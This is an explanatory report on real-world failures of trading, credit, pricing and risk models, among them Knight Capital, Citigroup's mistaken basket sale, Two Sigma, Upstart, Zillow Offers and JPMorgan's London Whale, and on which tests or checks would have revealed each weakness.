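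Too much market exposure when shares fall and too little when they rise can both hurt a fund's returns. Suppose a fund aims for 40% exposure, and shares fall 20% and then rise 47%, roughly as the S&P 500 did that year. With a steady 40% exposure, the fund would gain about 9%. If its exposure is instead 60% during the fall and 10% during the rise, it loses about 8%, even if its choice of shares makes no difference.

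Renaissance also told clients that funds relying on "models that are trained on historical data" could unsurprisingly have abnormal results in an abnormal year, according to Bloomberg (2020). This is true, but a tester can simulate abnormal data in advance to see how a hedging model reacts. Simulated crashes followed by rebounds of different speeds would probably have shown the overcorrection. Block-bootstrapped histories might have been enough, because the model responded badly to a fall and a recovery, and past data contain both. Renaissance hasn't published its tests, so it may have run such simulations and judged a rebound this fast too unlikely to matter.

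Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Investors Ditch Misfiring Quant Trade Losing Billions* reports that rigid risk controls forced many funds to cut their positions at the height of the sell-off, so they missed much of the recovery. At Los Angeles Capital Management, some of the signals that usually predicted share prices stopped working. A simulation that changes volatility but not the signals would show the effect of the risk controls, but the tester would also have to weaken the signals to reproduce their failure.

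### Crowded trades in 2025 and 2026

The losses of summer 2025 were slower and much smaller than those of 2007. According to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative equity funds lost 4.2% between the start of June and late July. US stocks rose about 8% over the same period.

MSCI, which sells risk models to such funds, found that heavily shorted shares rose, while shares of profitable companies and recent winners did badly. The usual risk model adds up the separate effects of a share's characteristics, but heavily shorted shares that were also unusually volatile rose by more than the sum of the two effects. MSCI also found that correlations within several groups of popular shares fell, which suggests that funds were closing crowded positions. It calls this explanation plausible, since it didn't have data on the funds' holdings.

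To test for this weakness, a fund could simulate its most heavily shorted shares rising together, with the most volatile rising the most. Shocking one characteristic at a time would miss the extra loss.

The episode may not count as a failure. Over 38 trading days, the length of the period MSCI studied, a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and annual volatility of 10% would have about a 5% chance of losing at least 4.2%, even if its forecasts were as good as ever. Average losses across many funds are stronger evidence of a common cause, but each owner had little reason to conclude that the fund's model had stopped working.

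Quantitative hedge funds recovered some of their July 2025 losses in the last week of the month. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reported on 24 July that they had lost 3.6% so far that month. Goldman Sachs put the loss for the full month at roughly 2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). A fund that cut its positions on the day of the Reuters report might have missed the recovery, as happened in 2007.

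Quantitative hedge funds had two similar episodes of losses in 2026. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) reports that, by Goldman Sachs's figures, they lost about 1% in the first half of January, mostly because of crowded American shares. UBS estimated a loss of 2.8% for US-focused funds. In July, Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reported that systematic funds' gain for the year had dropped from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%, which is a loss of about 3.1% in just over two weeks for a fund with those returns. Goldman Sachs attributed the loss to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market while chipmakers' shares were very volatile.

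Headlines about funds' worst returns in months are weak evidence that failures are becoming more common. Suppose a reporter checks funds' returns every ten trading days and writes a story whenever they are the worst in three months. Even if nothing in the market has changed, she will write roughly four stories a year.

### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports. In 45 minutes, its system turned 212 customer orders into about four million unwanted ones and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

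Knight had changed the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. The old code on that server had once counted the shares already traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight had since moved this counting function elsewhere and never retested the old code, which now kept sending orders even after an order was complete.

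The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors that day, and orders eligible for it activated the old code and set off the fault, as CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* describes. The servers with the right code handled these orders correctly, and changes in share prices had nothing to do with the fault, though the new orders could be called a covariate shift because the system hadn't handled such inputs before.

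Simulated markets would not have helped, because one of Knight's servers was running different code from the version meant to go live. A tester would have frozen the intended version, run it through a million market histories, and found that it stopped when each order was complete. Comparing the code on all the servers would have revealed the mistake, as would sending a few test orders through each server and checking that it stopped when they were complete.

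A limit on total positions could have reduced Knight's loss. Stopping all orders after five minutes would have prevented most of the unwanted trades, though the firm would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by then. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and hadn't properly reviewed how well its controls worked. The firm paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule.

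### Citigroup's basket sale

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader made a mistake while entering the order and created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. The FCA describes what happened next:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
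| Sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls blocked over half of the order, but the rest was still about 3,000 times the intended size. Better Regulation reports that the trader was able to override pop-up warnings because they were poorly designed. Press reports later put the bank's loss at about $50 million.

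The algorithm itself seems to have worked as intended, and began selling a large order in portions over the rest of the day. A tester could have run it through many falling markets without learning that a trader could send it $189 billion by mistake. It would have been far more useful to enter absurdly large orders in a test environment and check that the system rejected each one completely.

British regulators treated the case as a failure of controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another of £33.9 million, partly for breaches of the PRA's rules on algorithmic trading. This was the PRA's first enforcement case under those rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

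For other firms, however, the sale was a distribution shift, because Swedish shares briefly fell by around 8% with no news to explain it. A model that treats every sudden fall as a sign of bad news would have sold just before prices recovered. Other firms could add the episode to their historical replays.

### Two Sigma

In January 2025, the hedge fund firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges. According to the SEC, an employee made unauthorised changes to the parameters of 14 live trading models between November 2021 and August 2023. Some of the firm's funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while other clients' accounts earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million.

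Staff had known since at least March 2019 that too many people could alter these parameters, but the firm didn't fix the problem until August 2023. By then the firm was trading with versions that differed from the approved ones, so any tests of the approved versions did not cover them. Monitoring profits would not have reliably revealed the changes, since some funds did better because of them.

An automatic comparison of each live model with its approved version would have detected the first change within a day. This check requires much less computation than a Monte Carlo-style test. The Monte Carlo-style test also depends on the check, because the failure rate it measures applies only to the version tested.

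### Language models with real money

Evidence from language models trading real money is very limited. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Four lost money, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, gained about 22%.

The ranking is weak evidence of skill because the models could borrow heavily and the trial was short. If Bitcoin's annual volatility is 50%, a typical move over 17 days is about 11%. At ten times leverage, that move would double an account or wipe it out. A backtest on older prices could have shown how much risk the models tended to take, but they might have remembered those prices. The trial was therefore a sensible small release, with at most $60,000 at risk, but a firm would have to repeat it in many different markets to estimate how often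 a model fails.

### A count by cause

Leaving out the Nof1 trial, which was an experiment, there are eight episodes:

| Episode | Main cause | Test or check that would probably have shown the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Other funds selling the same positions | Reverse stress test in which all positions lose together |
| Renaissance, 2020 | Hedging models that reacted badly to the crash and rebound | Simulated crashes followed by fast recoveries |
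| Summer 2025, January 2026 and June–July 2026 | Crowded positions, according to banks and analysts | Joint rises in the most heavily shorted shares, with other funds closing the same positions |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | Test orders on every server |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A mistyped order and weak blocks | Absurdly large orders in a test environment |
| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | Unauthorised changes to parameters | Automatic comparison with the approved version |

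Of the eight failures, four seem to have come from crowding, three from problems with code or controls, and one from a faulty reaction to a changed market. These proportions shouldn't guide how a firm divides its testing budget, because the public cases are a biased sample.

Regulators documented only the three failures of code or controls. They can fine firms that break rules about controls, but it isn't an offence for a model's forecasts to stop working. Suppose forecasts that stopped working caused 90 failures and weak controls caused 10. If regulators publish half of the control failures and journalists learn of one in fifty of the others, the public will hear of about seven failures, and weak controls will have caused five of those but only a tenth of the full 100.

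Firms also have good reasons to hide losses. Khandani and Lo note that hedge funds report to commercial databases voluntarily, which biases any sample drawn from them. A fund whose model slowly stops earning money can close without explaining why, and a firm that finds a fault before release usually has no reason to tell anyone. Public cases therefore can't show how many failures testing has prevented.

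## Failures of credit, pricing and risk models in use

Credit and pricing models usually fail more slowly than trading systems, because borrowers take years to repay and a house takes months to resell. The best recent evidence comes from two American companies, Upstart and Zillow. Both are publicly traded, so they have to report losses that a private fund could choose not to disclose, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

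### Upstart's loans of 2021 and 2022

Upstart runs a lending marketplace in which its machine-learning model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and banks and investors fund the loans. Government payments made defaults unusually rare in 2020 and much of 2021, and defaults rose once the payments ended.

In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst had downgraded Upstart's shares because more borrowers were falling behind on loans that backed its 2021 bonds. In August, *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, by Upstart's chief executive (Girouard, 2022), gave expected returns for loans made from 2018 to 2021. For institutional investors, Girouard expected 12 quarterly groups of loans to beat their target returns and five to miss them. These counts add up to 17, but the period has only 16 quarters, so at least one is probably wrong. Someone who had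 put the same amount into every quarter's loans, including those that banks kept, could expect a return of 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%.

The average combines loans that benefited from the government payments with loans that didn't. It also gives each quarter the same weight, although Upstart lent far more in 2021 than in 2018. And 9.8% was a forecast, because many of the loans still had years to run.

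Girouard argued that the model was more accurate than ever because it separated good borrowers from bad ones five times as precisely as the standard FICO credit score. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate how many will default. Girouard accepted that the model couldn't reliably predict major economic events, and said it was meant to react quickly to them and to earn its target return on average over a full credit cycle.

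### Measuring the economy's effect

In March 2023, Upstart (2023) launched the Upstart Macro Index to estimate how much of the change in defaults came from the economy. In Upstart's *Leaders in Lending*, a podcast, co-founder Paul Gu explained that a reference model holds the type of borrower constant. In simplified form:

$$\text{index}_t\approx\frac{\text{default rate in month }t}{\text{default rate of similar borrowers in an average economy}}$$

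According to Upstart (2026), the index has been above 1.0 since February 2022, peaked at 1.68 in January 2024 and was 1.53 on 3 November 2026. Upstart notes that defaults will typically exceed the forecast if the index rises significantly after a loan is made.

The index can be used to apply Model B's failure criterion, under which a model fails if defaults exceed 1.5 times the prediction. If Upstart's model assumed an index of 1.0 when it priced a loan, the index would have to average more than 1.5 afterwards for the model to fail. If it assumed 0.8, because government payments were still holding defaults down, an average above 1.2 would be enough. Loans from 2021 could therefore have failed in conditions in which loans from late 2022 would have passed, because by then the model assumed a weaker economy.

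However, the index can't prove that the economy caused the extra defaults, because it includes any increase that the borrowers' recorded characteristics don't explain in the reference model. If a weaker economy raised defaults by 20% and a hidden change in who applied raised them by another 25%, the index would be 1.5. Upstart says its thousands of variables control for such changes, but outsiders can't check this. The baseline may also come from unusually good years, since the index has stayed above "normal" for more than four years, even though unemployment was only 4.3% in April 2026.

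Investors could be repaid even if the predictions were wrong. The credit-rating agency KBRA (2026) reported that all notes from a September 2021 Upstart deal had been paid in full. In such deals, loan interest and a reserve of extra loans usually absorb the first losses, so a noteholder's failure criterion is much looser than Model B's.

Simulating a modest shift would have revealed the danger in 2021, when everyone knew the government payments were temporary. If the model assumed an index of 0.8, a return to normal would bring defaults to 1.25 times the prediction, and conditions 20% worse than normal would bring them to the limit of 1.5. The tester wouldn't have needed to know the cause, because raising default rates directly by 20%, 40% and 60% covers both mass unemployment and the high inflation of 2022. A scenario based on mass unemployment would have missed the inflation.

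### An overreaction in 2025

Upstart then worked to make its model respond faster to the economy, and in the third quarter of 2025 the model seems to have responded too strongly. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) describes how the index rose by almost 0.2 points and then fell back. The model responded to the rise by approving fewer people, raising interest rates and sometimes offering smaller loans. Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which reduced the interest available to cover defaults and pushed rates up further.

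The share of Upstart's loan applications that became loans fell from 23.9% in the previous quarter to 20.6%. Upstart made 428,056 loans, which at 20.6% implies about 2.08 million applications, consistent with the more than 2 million it reported. At the previous quarter's rate, those applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans, worth roughly $460 million at the average size of $6,670. *Upstart stock drops as AI model ‘overreacts’ to macro signals* (Pape) reports that Upstart lent $2.9 billion when analysts had expected $3.3 billion, so the lower rate could explain the whole shortfall. Some of the drop may have come from a different mix of applicants, though Upstart attributed most of it to the model.

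Girouard said on the call that the model was "maybe overreacting", while Upstart (2025) said in its results release that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". Both statements can be true if the design was too sensitive. Gu blamed part of the reaction on sampling error. Upstart wants its model to detect trouble in particular groups, such as federal employees, but small groups have too few defaults for a precise estimate.

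Revisions to the index indicate how noisy it is. Upstart first reported a rise from 1.36 in February 2026 to 1.42 in March. Upstart (2026) later revised these readings to 1.35 and 1.37, which removed two-thirds of the rise. Since July 2026, Upstart has revised published readings only to fix errors or reflect a major upgrade. This makes the series easier to read but removes routine revisions as a check on noise.

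Model B's failure criterion would not catch an overreaction, because a lender that rejects too many good borrowers has few defaults. The tester needs a second criterion, for example that approvals must not fall by more than 10% when the true risk is unchanged. She can then generate many repayment histories from a constant economy, run the recalibration on each, and count how often approvals fall by more than 10%. This test requires no guess about the future, so the argument for it from Upstart's experience doesn't depend on hindsight.

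The two kinds of error are hard to reduce together. Suppose each month's measurement $u_t$ of the economy has a random error of 5%, and the model updates its estimate with weight $\lambda$ on the newest figure:

$$\hat u_t=(1-\lambda)\,\hat u_{t-1}+\lambda u_t$$

| Weight on the newest month | Typical random error in the estimate | Share of a lasting change absorbed after three months |
|---|---|---|
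| 0.1 | 1.1% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 88% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 100% |

Setting the weight low repeats the mistake of 2021, and setting it high repeats that of 2025. Better measurement helps avoid both mistakes, and Gu said new techniques had cut the measurement error by about half. Upstart expected them to halve the unwanted monthly swings in approvals too, but that expectation will remain untested until the economy changes again.

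It is also too early to call the caution of 2025 a mistake. The index rose from 1.37 for January 2026 to 1.53 for that November, although Upstart changed how it dates readings between the two. Some of the loans the model rejected would still have been outstanding when conditions got worse.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow closed the business in November 2021.

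On the earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) gave what amounts to a failure criterion. Its profit or loss per home, as a share of revenue, had to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. The company had used historical data and many simulations to test whether this was possible. It gained 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Both figures fail the criterion, although the gain was easy to mistake for success.

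The losses grew because Zillow was buying homes so fast. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter (Zillow, 2021). The home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax.

Zillow is a rare public case of a firm that says it ran simulations and failed anyway. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company's models had not included such a market as a possibility. Suppose the simulations drew quarterly results from a normal distribution centred on zero, with 95% of them within two percentage points of zero. A gain of 5.76% would then occur less than once in 100 million quarters, so running more simulations would not have helped.

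### Forecasts, sellers and managers

Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, said that the forecasts had first failed to keep up with rising prices. Price growth then slowed sharply, and Zillow had agreed to pay more for the homes than it could resell them for. A simple example gives an error similar in size to Zillow's. If prices have been rising 1.5% a month and the model assumes they will continue to, it forecasts a 9.3% gain over six months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the gain is 3.0%, and the home sells for 5.8% less than forecast even though prices never fell.

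Such a slowdown was plausible in advance, because American house prices had gone from fast growth to decline within about a year in 2006. A tester could have found the weakness by simulating a change in price growth between Zillow's buying and selling the homes.

Sellers made the problem worse. *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) examines companies that buy homes through online platforms. They earned a spread of about 5% and mostly bought where automated valuations were accurate. A quick offer doesn't account for features that an algorithm can't easily record, such as a noisy neighbour, so owners are more likely to accept when the offer is too high. Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, one of the researchers, wasn't surprised by Zillow's failure.

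Zillow said that about 10% of serious sellers took its offers. Suppose its valuations were right on average, with errors that had a standard deviation of 4%. If owners knew the true value of their homes and only the 10% who got the most generous offers accepted, Zillow would overpay by an average of 7%. If the correlation between overpaying and acceptance were 0.3, it would still overpay by an average of 2.1%, enough to use up its whole margin for error. A backtest on all homes sold in a city would not show this, because it includes homes whose owners would have refused Zillow's offer.

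But selection by sellers can't explain why Zillow went from a large gain to a large loss, because it affected the company in both quarters. Managers' decisions may explain part of the change. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) recounts investors' allegations about "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with competitors. They say that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% (a case summary by Midpage says 4% to 8%) and that purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow allegedly also reduced renovations and contractors' pay, so contractors turned down work and unsold homes piled up.

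Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* adds a possible motive. According to the court documents, the algorithms had underestimated price growth, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. Zillow says in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that it made manual adjustments to improve the algorithms' accuracy, and that it closed the business because it couldn't predict prices well enough. No court has decided who is right. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

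The size of the average increase matters more than the maximum. If managers added 3% on average and the final loss was 6%, their additions would account for half of the loss, and the remaining 3% would still exceed the two-point limit. If they added 6% on average, their additions would account for all of it. In both cases, a tester would need to treat the algorithm and the manual additions as one model, because a test of the algorithm alone would not have covered the prices Zillow offered.

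Before closing its home-buying business, Zillow put the price swings it had just seen into its financial model. Chief executive Rich Barton said the results showed a high likelihood that growing the business to the size it needed would endanger the whole company at some point. Fortune (2021) quotes his conclusion that this size "would require too much equity capital". Zillow could have run the same calculation in 2018 with larger forecast errors, and might then have kept the business small until it knew how large the errors were.

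### British banks' models in 2020

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks in Britain about how Covid had affected their machine learning. About 35% reported that their models performed worse. Half said that machine learning and data science had become more important for their future operations.

The 35% is hard to interpret because the survey took place about five months after the first lockdown, and many borrowers had payment holidays. No bank could yet have applied a criterion based on twelve months of defaults. Banks could see changes in their models' inputs and in outcomes that arrive quickly, such as card spending or fraud. The other banks' reports of no decline are therefore weak evidence that their credit models still worked.

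A recession scenario written in 2019 would probably have been wrong about defaults. In the United States, unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, yet default rates on most types of loans fell, which Girouard attributes to government stimulus. Banks could not reasonably have been expected to predict that combination, but a tester who varied unemployment and default rates separately would have included it and found that a model relying on unemployment could greatly overstate losses.

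Many banks corrected their loss estimates by hand during the pandemic. This was reasonable when the model's past data held little information about lockdowns, but such corrections have the same drawback as Zillow's, because the tested model no longer produces the final number. Upstart instead built regular recalibration into its system. A tester can run an automatic recalibration on thousands of simulated histories, which she can't do with a committee's judgement.

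### JPMorgan's London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The bank's Chief Investment Office held positions so large that other traders called the London trader who placed them the "London Whale". The bank's inquiry and a US Senate subcommittee described how a new value-at-risk (VaR) model had made the positions look safer.

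In January 2012, the value-at-risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office rose enough to push the whole bank over its VaR limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and, at the end of the month, approved a new model for the office. The office's reported VaR halved overnight, from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become any safer. In April, JPMorgan reported the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million. In May, it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

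The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, it was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

$$\frac{110-100}{(110+100)/2}=9.5\%,\qquad \frac{110-100}{110+100}=4.8\%$$

The bank's inquiry concluded that this error probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the VaR.

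The validators noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model after requiring only limited backtesting. The person who built it had never developed a VaR model before and had little support. The office wanted the lower VaR figure quickly and pressed the validators to hurry. Nine months earlier, American regulators had told banks in SR 11-7 to have independent people challenge their models.

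The validators could have found this error by generating rates with a known volatility and checking whether the model recovered it. This test is much simpler than a simulated crisis and requires neither a distribution shift nor hindsight. If returns are normal, a model that halves their volatility would have about 31 exceptions in 250 simulated days, and its chance of landing in the Basel Committee's green zone would be below one in a billion.

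Even a correct VaR would have understated the danger. The final loss was about 48 times the restated average VaR, because VaR covers a single day and the bank needed months to exit positions this large. A reverse stress test could have estimated how far prices would have to move against the bank, before it could sell, to cause a loss of $1 billion. The correct VaR would at least have kept the office over its limit, and its managers would have had to reduce the positions or justify them to the rest of the bank.
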